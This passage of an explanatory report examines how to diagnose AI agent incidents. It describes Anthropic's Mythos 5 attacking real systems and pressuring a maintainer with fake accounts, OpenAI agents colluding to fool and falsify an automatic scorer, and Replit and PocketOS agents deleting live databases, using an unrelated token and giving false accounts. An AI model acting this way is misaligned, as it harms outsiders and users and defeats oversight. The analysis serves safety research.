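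The method has weaknesses. Made-up replies can never quite match the original environment, and a model restarted halfway through an attack may continue partly because the record shows it already attacking. Other language models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

### Looking at internal activations

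A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it produces each word. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in ordinary English, and another that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. At 234 actions, Mythos 5's notes described the environment as simulated, but at 44 of these the first tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The second tool detected slightly more doubt, of the kind associated with words like "probably", than in comparable text.

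The first tool also described some of the model's answers as rationalisation, but it did so reliably in only 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. These descriptions may just restate the text, because a model writing out an argument for continuing is constructing a justification whether or not it believes the argument. The tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A company that rents its agent through a developer's online service would not normally be able to examine the model's activations.

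### Recreating the situation

Reruns of an incident cannot show how often a model would get into such a situation and behave badly from the start. Anthropic therefore built simulated capture-the-flag exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, with an AI auditor standing in for the outside world. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

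These figures show that Mythos 5 was unusual, but not that the models improved steadily. The older Opus 4.6 scored 21 per cent, better than both newer models.

The absolute rates are hard to apply to real work because the auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent meets an impossible task with unclear limits. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated in its notes. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was a simulation. The environments were in fact simulated, so the test can show that a model will act badly when it thinks nothing is real, but not how carefully it would check before acting on a real system.

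A separate set of simulations gave agents ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic considers the behaviour in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the agent to attack anything. The programming results suggest that an impossible task may be enough to produce a milder version of that behaviour.

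Anthropic also looked for a cause in the models' training and found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward an agent for accepting that a legitimate obstacle has made its task impossible. It released the version without those exercises, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. Much of the training also takes place in simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, the false belief is partly a learned error, but the readiness to cause damage inside anything that might be a simulation is a separate problem.

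### A second incident with the same model

In the same month, Mythos 5 attacked real people during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Here the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. AISI's August paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, left uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

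Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. In an October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before the attack to add facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

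With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked even though, when asked in the same circumstances, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

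An agent with a hidden goal would have little reason to volunteer that its next step was harmful and forbidden. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without details of the training. If a company interviews its agent after an incident, the agent may therefore explain the rules correctly and still break them again later.

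Their study also supports Anthropic's finding of bias. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless but unbiased reasoning would sometimes have erred in the other direction.

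### Evidence against a goal of the model's own

In the four incidents at Anthropic, each model worked alone, made no attempt to hide its actions, and did only what served its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, and Axios interpreted the first three incidents the same way in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

Stronger evidence of confusion comes from models that tried to stop or stopped when allowed to. Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. Anthropic also reran the internal research model's trace with an added instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model gave up within four turns every time it was restarted near the point where it discovered that its target was gone. When restarted from a later point, after it had deliberated about whether the internet was real, it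 gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of reruns. Allowing the model to quit is close to withdrawing the user's task, the test that separates an overeager agent from a misaligned one. An agent seeking access to outside systems for its own purposes would have had little reason to quit.

Anthropic does not report the same test for Mythos 5, where it would have been most useful. The absence of concealment is also less reassuring than it sounds, since an agent that has convinced itself it is in a simulation sees no reason to hide its actions. Even so, Mythos 5's conduct is best described as extreme and reckless overeager behaviour. Anthropic calls this misalignment, a broader term than misaligned intent, because the fault lay in the model's dispositions and more information did not correct it.

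An independent investigation may still change this assessment. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to traces from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its traces with METR. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

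### OpenAI's agents knew more

METR has already reported on the Hugging Face break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its own staff and one researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI and two outside research groups published their accounts on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

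OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to security exercises, some of them impossible by accident. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. After reading the traces, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

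A false belief explains much less in this case. The agents were badly mistaken in thinking the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. It would have accepted a flag they had already worked out. But correcting that mistake would only have made the cheating easier. OpenAI did not want fake passes, and the agents kept working towards them despite repeated obstacles. About 7 per cent of the traces METR examined contained falsified entries, all apparently small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents always described the scorer in their notes as the target of the deception, never a human.

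This fits the definition of misaligned intent more clearly than anything in Anthropic's incidents, though the aim grew out of the assigned task. It also can't be explained by each agent pursuing its own score, because some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing to gain information for the others.

METR relied mainly on the agents' notes and messages, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. Its researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it with edited evidence. But the notes in this case are incriminating, because an innocent agent has little reason to write that it is helping to fool the scorer. A note like "this is only a simulation" would be weaker evidence, since innocent and guilty agents may both write it.

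### Putting a probability on intent

Evidence should change an investigator's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives the size of the change.

Suppose a company's agent has damaged an outside system, and the company starts with a 5 per cent probability that the cause was misaligned intent. The trace then shows that the agent carried on after clear signs that the system was real. Suppose that an agent with misaligned intent would do this 80 per cent of the time, and that agents without it would do so 20 per cent of the time. The evidence is four times likelier under intent, and the revised probability is

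(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 17 per cent.

The company should take intent more seriously than before, but it is still probably not the cause. The figures are invented, and it helps to see what they imply for 1,000 similar incidents once recklessness has a row of its own:

| Cause | Incidents | Agent carries on despite the signs | Share of those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
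| Honest mistake | 750 | 30 (4%) | 13% |
| Recklessness | 200 | 160 (80%) | 70% |
| Misaligned intent | 50 | 40 (80%) | 17% |

When the evidence makes an honest mistake less likely, most of that probability shifts to recklessness. An investigator who considered only confusion and intent might treat all evidence against confusion as evidence of a hidden goal. Anthropic's diagnosis shifted in much the same way between July and September, from honest mistake toward recklessness.

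In this example, reckless agents and agents with misaligned intent ignore warnings equally often, so ignored warnings cannot help distinguish them. Offering the agent a chance to abandon the task without penalty might. Suppose 90 per cent of mistaken or reckless agents would accept, but only 30 per cent of agents with misaligned intent would. The probability of misaligned intent would then fall from 17 to about 7 per cent if the agent accepted, and rise to about 60 per cent if it refused.

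The agent's own explanation changes the probability of misaligned intent far less. If 90 per cent of agents would say they thought the system was simulated, whatever the true cause, the probability stays at 17 per cent. If only 60 per cent of agents with misaligned intent would say so, it falls to 12 per cent.

Investigators can make mistakes by counting one fact twice. A second piece of evidence that was also four times as likely under intent as under confusion would raise the probability of intent from 17 to 46 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. An agent's notes and its later answers about those notes are not independent, because the answers are based on the same record.

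The initial estimate of the probability of intent matters as much as the evidence. With the same trace, a company that began at 1 per cent would end at 4 per cent, and one that began at 20 per cent would end at 50 per cent. Nobody has a well-founded initial estimate. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, so a clean report from the developer does not justify starting very low.

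A company can rely less on that guess by running tests whose results would differ sharply depending on which remaining explanation is true. It needs the full trace, the agent's instructions and settings, and continued access to the same version of the model to do this. The Hugging Face investigators did not have that access, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

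## What incident records show and what they miss

A company might use public records of past failures to estimate a starting probability for misaligned intent. Those records are only as reliable as the accounts behind them, and even in well-known incidents the accounts disagree on facts that bear on the cause.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software on request. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

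The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin found no way to enforce it. Replit did not automatically separate the development version of an app from the live one, so an agent working on the development version could change the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of the two versions, a better way of restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

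The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier version was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the feature, and the published accounts don't show which is right.

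The agent had also produced fake data and false reports. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complains about these before he discovers the deletion, and he says they were covering up bugs. Fake records made after the deletion could have been an attempt to hide it, but earlier ones fit the apparent-success-seeking that Redwood Research described. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent admitted it.

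The second deletion took nine seconds. On 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it also permitted deletions. Deleting the volume removed the live database and the backups stored with it.

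The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. It also admitted that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that its rules forbade destructive commands without a request. An agent's confession is weak evidence, but Railway confirmed that the agent took a token from the user's machine and used it to call the delete command. The guess looks like an honest mistake and the use of the token looks like overeager behaviour, so a label that allows only one cause would omit the other.

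PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had lost their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

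Crane and Railway still dispute two facts. Crane wrote that the recent backups were gone and that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He said narrower tokens existed but admitted that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both men had a reason to place the blame elsewhere, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was writing for Railway. They agree that Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

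### How the records collect cases and code the cause

In *Incident 1152*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Replit, editors combined five press reports into one description. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) covers the same case in a monitor that collects news stories automatically and uses AI to label them. For *Scheming in the wild*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched social media instead of the press. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much shorter list, containing only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

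| Record | Where cases come from | How it codes the cause | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press reports, grouped by editors | Categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, applied by a machine | Failures without press coverage |
| OECD monitor | News stories, gathered automatically | A label and explanation written by AI | Facts that emerge after the story |
| *Scheming in the wild* | Posts on X with a screenshot or a link to a chat | An AI model's score for evidence of scheming | Ordinary errors, and failures that users cannot share |
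| METR | Its own tests, developers' publications and two anonymous company reports | Separate scales for overreach and deception | Honest mistakes, and cases companies did not catch or report |

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues and classifies AI risks. Its "intent" category covers whether a report presents the harm as an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. A machine coded the Replit deletion as "unintentional" and filed it under "lack of capability or robustness".

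That may be right about the lost data, but it doesn't account for the agent breaking the freeze. An agent that misreads an instruction and one that ignores it would both be coded as "unintentional" if neither expected to lose the data. This puts overeager behaviour in the same category as honest mistakes, even though the two call for different precautions. The coding also depends on how journalists reported the incident, because the machine had no trace of the agent's actions.

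News reports contain errors, and so do the incident summaries based on them. According to the OECD entry, the data loss at Replit was permanent, although the rollback worked, and the agent faked data to cover up the deletion. In The Register's account, the agent faked data before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's editors noted that the agent was wrong about the rollback but still reported "significant data loss". Their summary on the *PocketOS* page, based on three reports, is more accurate and includes the recovery. It also lists Anysphere among Cursor's developers, whereas Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor.

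Labels can also become outdated as new findings emerge. In the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, dated 1 September 2026, the AI-written explanation attributes Anthropic's cybersecurity-test incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That was close to Anthropic's July diagnosis, which the company revised in its full assessment of 9 September. The entry still lists a malfunction and three affected organisations. It also gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were assigned to break into a machine. A researcher who used the monitor to count malfunctions would include incidents that Anthropic now attributes largely to recklessness.

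Two records can disagree about what looks like the same event. By March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, founder of the training community DataTalks.Club, had lost 2.5 years of data when Claude Code ran commands that dismantled his live servers and backups during a migration. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance and weak safeguards, which are failings of the people involved. *Scheming in the wild* lists a matching deletion, also of 2.5 years of data, as an example of harm from scheming-related behaviour.

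More reliable labels would require facts that press reports seldom contain. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. The Decoder's list of what they should establish first includes which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. With those facts, an editor could at least distinguish a missing safeguard from an agent that tried to get around one.

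### Searching X for signs of scheming

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory tests of scheming can be artificial, and a model may detect that it is being tested. From 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, it collected 3,391,950 posts from X. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95 per cent of them, leaving 183,420 posts, which the Centre treated as transcripts of conversations with AI systems.

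Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 required a screenshot or transcript in which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one. Its instructions were to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to default to mundane error when in doubt. In all, 895 posts scored at least 5, and after the Centre merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained.

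"Scheming-related" covers much more than scheming. It includes openly acting against the user's wishes, as well as hiding something without a misaligned goal. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level at which the behaviour should clearly be more than an ordinary error, and none scored 9.

In the only incident to score 8, the agent acted openly. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which had not called for anything of the kind. The agent had persisted when it met an obstacle, and it had harmed an outsider.

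Some of the lower-scoring cases involved more concealment. In one, a Claude agent wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then told the user that they had sent the message. The agent may have deliberately faked the approval so that the release could go ahead, or it may have mistaken its own message for the user's. Language models are prone to this confusion because they receive the whole conversation as one text.

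Defaulting to error in doubtful cases makes the total harder to dismiss as alarmism, but it doesn't resolve the doubt. The total also still includes at least one error. Google's coding tool, Antigravity, wiped a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs, because it had misinterpreted an instruction to clear a cache, according to the study. Other cases rest on what an agent admitted when its user confronted it. In one, an agent said it had recommended a design because of a "control bias" that kept it at the centre of the system. A model may produce such a confession because the user's question suggested it.

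Two experts rated 52 of the posts by hand to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined view was 0.77. The model therefore reads a post about as well as an expert does. But the experts and the model read the same screenshots, mostly without the agent's full instructions or trace, so they could all make the same mistake.

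Because the scoring rule pushes ordinary errors below the threshold, the study's 698 incidents cannot show how common incompetence is relative to misaligned intent. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and the Centre found the most severe cases hard to attribute to scheming. Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent, in charge of a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Poor judgement or a misunderstood request could explain both incidents.

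The Centre's most quoted result is that the number of incidents it counted rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that complained about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. If people had merely been talking more about scheming, incidents should have grown at about the same pace as the talk. Statistical tests also show that the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show what caused it.

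### METR's two scales

METR (2026) scores each incident on its list for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sealed test environment. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. An agent that takes a forbidden access key and reports it scores only on overreach, while one that stays within its permissions but invents its results scores mainly on deception.

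This is more informative than labeling an incident "intentional" or "unintentional". The PocketOS agent would score for overreach, at least for using a token from an unrelated file, but probably not for deception, since it explained what it had done when asked. The Replit agent's deception score would depend on whether it knew its reports were false. Neither case is on the list, because its public cases all come from documents Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models.

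The list had 44 incidents in summer 2026. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

Reading 25 out of 44 as a rate of 57 per cent would be misleading. The list deliberately leaves out honest mistakes. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of models' capabilities, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two companies' incidents were submitted anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect the amount it publishes at least as much as its models' behaviour.

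The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply, because it again requires establishing what an agent knew. METR has the full transcripts of its own tests, but the public descriptions are often only a few sentences long, which METR acknowledges makes them harder to grade. Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the grading, and seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card.

A company should therefore not use either 57 per cent or the Centre's rate of 30 high-scoring incidents out of 698 as its starting probability that a new incident involves misaligned intent. Both figures cover only incidents found by searching for misbehaviour. The list is more useful as a record of what agents have done, which a company can compare with the permissions it plans to grant.

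### The missing denominator

To know how often agents fail, one needs the number of failures and the number of tasks they attempted. The records supply a part of the first number and none of the second. The number of incidents in a record is roughly the number of tasks, multiplied by the failure rate per task, multiplied by the share of failures that somebody notices and reports. A 4.9-fold rise is compatible with very different changes in the failure rate:

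| What might have happened | Growth in tasks | Change in failure rate | Growth in share reported | Growth in recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behaved worse | × 1.75 | × 2 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |
| Agents behaved the same | × 3.5 | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |
| Agents behaved better | × 7 | × 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 4.9 |

The figures in the middle columns are invented. The Centre acknowledges that its method cannot provide the denominator. Its study period included the releases of OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, and several models built for agent work, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison with general discussion of scheming corrects for public attention but not for the number of people who had started giving agents access to their files.

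Spending gives a rough idea of usage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the growth of business spending on the most advanced AI at more than 300 per cent in 2025, which is at least a fourfold rise. At a steady fourfold annual rate, spending would have grown about 1.6-fold in the four months between the Centre's first and last months, leaving a threefold rise in incidents unexplained. But total spending includes chatbots and other uses that cannot delete anything, and spending on agents may have grown much faster than the total. The calculation makes it less likely that increased usage alone caused the rise in incidents, but does not rule it out.

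Trout and colleagues try to adjust for usage directly by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. Each index combines several imperfect measures into a single measure of change over time. If incidents grow faster than usage, the ratio rises, which suggests that each unit of use has become more dangerous or that people have become better at reporting harm.

One unusual measure could heavily affect the result, so the report includes two sensitivity tests. A leave-one-out test drops each measure in turn, recalculates the ratio and plots the spread of results as a band. A leave-two-out test does the same with every pair. Suppose three measures of incidents show growth of 2, 3 and 10 times, and usage has grown fourfold. The simple average of the three is 5, so the ratio has risen to 1.25. Without the third measure, the average is 2.5 and the ratio has fallen to about 0.63. An analyst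 who saw only the first result would conclude that AI was becoming more dangerous, but the leave-one-out test would show that this conclusion depended on a single measure.

These tests cannot detect a bias that all the measures share. If every measure of incidents depends on press coverage and journalists become more interested in AI, all the measures will rise together. Leaving one out will then make little difference, and the narrow band will look reassuring. Trout and colleagues discuss the biases of each index separately, and whether the ratio measures what it is supposed to.

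Even a perfect ratio of this kind would be of limited use to a company deciding what permissions to give its agents. It covers frontier AI in general, from chatbots that invent a refund policy to agents that can delete a server, and it tracks changes in failures rather than how often they occur. If the ratio rose by a quarter, failures could have gone from four to five in a million tasks, or from four to five in a hundred. A company can learn more from its own logs, which record how many jobs its agents ran as well as how many went wrong.

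### Failures that leave no record

Most unrecorded incidents are probably missing for ordinary reasons. Users may not notice a failure or think it worth posting, and employees often cannot share what happened at work. Developers also hold many cases they have not published. Axios reported in September 2026, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. It described the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of these episodes may prove trivial, but they greatly outnumber METR's 44 incidents and the Centre's 698.

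Better reporting would recover some of these. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require disclosure of severe incidents, and that the United States set up a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on NASA's aviation database. The research organisation Transluce doesn't rely on users or developers to come forward. Its *Incident Investigations* publishes signs of agent activity that researchers and volunteers find on the public internet. One post from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching archives of historical newspapers, with the model and the operator both unknown. Nobody can tell from such traces whether an agent was disobeying its principal, because the principal's instructions are unknown.

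Concealment is a separate problem that better reporting does not solve. If an agent hides its misbehaviour well enough, no user complains, no journalist writes about it and no editor opens an entry. METR found that no agent on its list had effectively erased its logs, but this is partly because an agent that had done so would have removed the evidence that could put it on the list.

Incident records will contain no cases of successful concealment whether it never happens or happens once in every thousand jobs. The absence of cases is therefore no reason to prefer either view, or to conclude that successful concealment is common. It should not make a company more or less worried than it already was. If someone takes the absence as proof of skilful hiding, no record could ever count against their view.

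Agents that sometimes fail to conceal their actions leave evidence. If half of all attempts at concealment succeed, five failed attempts in the records imply about five undetected successes. If 90 per cent succeed, the same five failures imply 45, and if 99 per cent succeed, they imply 495. Investigators cannot work out the success rate from the number of failures alone, but they can get a clue from how close those attempts came to working. If agents often erased their tracks completely, investigators should also find attempts that nearly worked, such as a log with most of the evidence removed. The agents on METR's list mostly told lies that checking the log would have exposed.

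That is modest evidence against widespread successful concealment by the models of early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the models that have replaced them, which may be better at hiding. It also gives little reason for a company to feel safe if it keeps logs but never reads them, since even a crude lie will work there.

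## Whether more capable agents will fail at random or with purpose

Incident records describe agents that companies have already used, many of which developers have since replaced, so anyone setting permissions also has to guess how the next agents will fail. As agents improve, most of the remaining failures might be purposeful, because a capable agent makes few mistakes and is good at getting what it aims for. Or capable agents might keep failing at random, in ways that serve no aim.

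Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this question by measuring how much a model's errors vary across many attempts at the same task. The title refers to a theory that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed in 2023: the more intelligent something is, the less well any single goal explains its behaviour.

### Consistent and inconsistent error

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is wrong in a consistent way, which statisticians call bias. A scale that gives the same person a different reading each time has variance. For repeated attempts at one task, the two add up to the total error:

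error = bias² + variance

The error is the average squared distance between the attempts and the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance between the attempts and their own average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, which is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency. It ranges from 0 per cent, when the model goes wrong in the same way every time, to 100 per cent, when the average attempt is right and all of the error comes from variance.

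Suppose each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
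| Fails once in 100 attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

For a single pass-or-fail task, incoherence therefore equals the success rate. Over many such tasks, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success on a rerun.

Hägele and colleagues wanted to separate the kind of error from the amount. The table shows that this works only in part, since an agent that improves from failing half the time to failing once in 100 attempts becomes much more "incoherent" as a result. The measure is more informative across a varied set of tasks. Of two agents that each fail half the time overall, one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest scores 0 per cent, while one with an even chance on every task scores 50 per cent.

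### Thirty attempts at every question

The main models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. All date from 2025, and far more capable models have since replaced them.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also worked as agents on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, where small automatic checks called unit tests determine whether the code works. Finally, they answered questions on topics such as being disconnected or having their training objectives changed.

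Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. For SWE-bench, they applied the pass-or-fail formula to each unit test. The multiple-choice results use a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and other versions gave similar patterns. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, there was no longer a single right answer, so they measured only how much the models' written answers differed from one another.

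### Longer jobs and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. This was true of every main model on the science questions, the software problems and the safety questions. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, though they chose this example because its answers varied unusually widely.

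The way incoherence is calculated does not explain the pattern. Models generally did worse on the longer software tasks, and a lower success rate would by itself have lowered incoherence.

Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain why errors are less consistent after longer reasoning. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Telling a model to reason for longer had a smaller effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

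Model size had a more mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that the networks learned the correct destination sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

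Combining several attempts had the clearest effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. If squared bias and variance both start at 0.25, averaging 32 attempts cuts variance to about 0.008 and incoherence from 50 to 3 per cent, so nearly all the remaining error is consistent.

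Hägele and colleagues point out that combining attempts is impractical when an action, such as deleting a database, cannot be undone. Several copies of an agent could still propose a command before any of them runs it.

### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

In the blog post accompanying the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that "future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents" than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

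They argue that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, and that people will give more capable agents longer tasks. Making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent. An agent pursuing a wrong goal would produce the same unwanted outcome repeatedly, so inconsistent failures suggest that the agent has no such goal. They conclude that if all this continues to hold for much more capable systems, most of those systems' failures will be accidents.

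The link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors is the best supported of these steps, but it has drawn an objection from *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long chain can justify several. Answers would then vary more with longer reasoning because of the nature of the questions, regardless of the model.

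This objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model less consistent. It matters less to a company that only wants a forecast, because long jobs are still associated with inconsistent failures. But cutting the agent's reasoning short might not make its errors more consistent.

Capable agents get longer tasks. Anthropic reports using its own models more widely, with more access and less frequent human involvement, as they became more reliable. However, a task that is hard for today's agent may be easy for its successor, and the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. The forecast therefore depends on assignments growing at least as fast as the agents' abilities. Such growth is likely in many companies, but the experiments did not test it.

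### Does size make errors less consistent?

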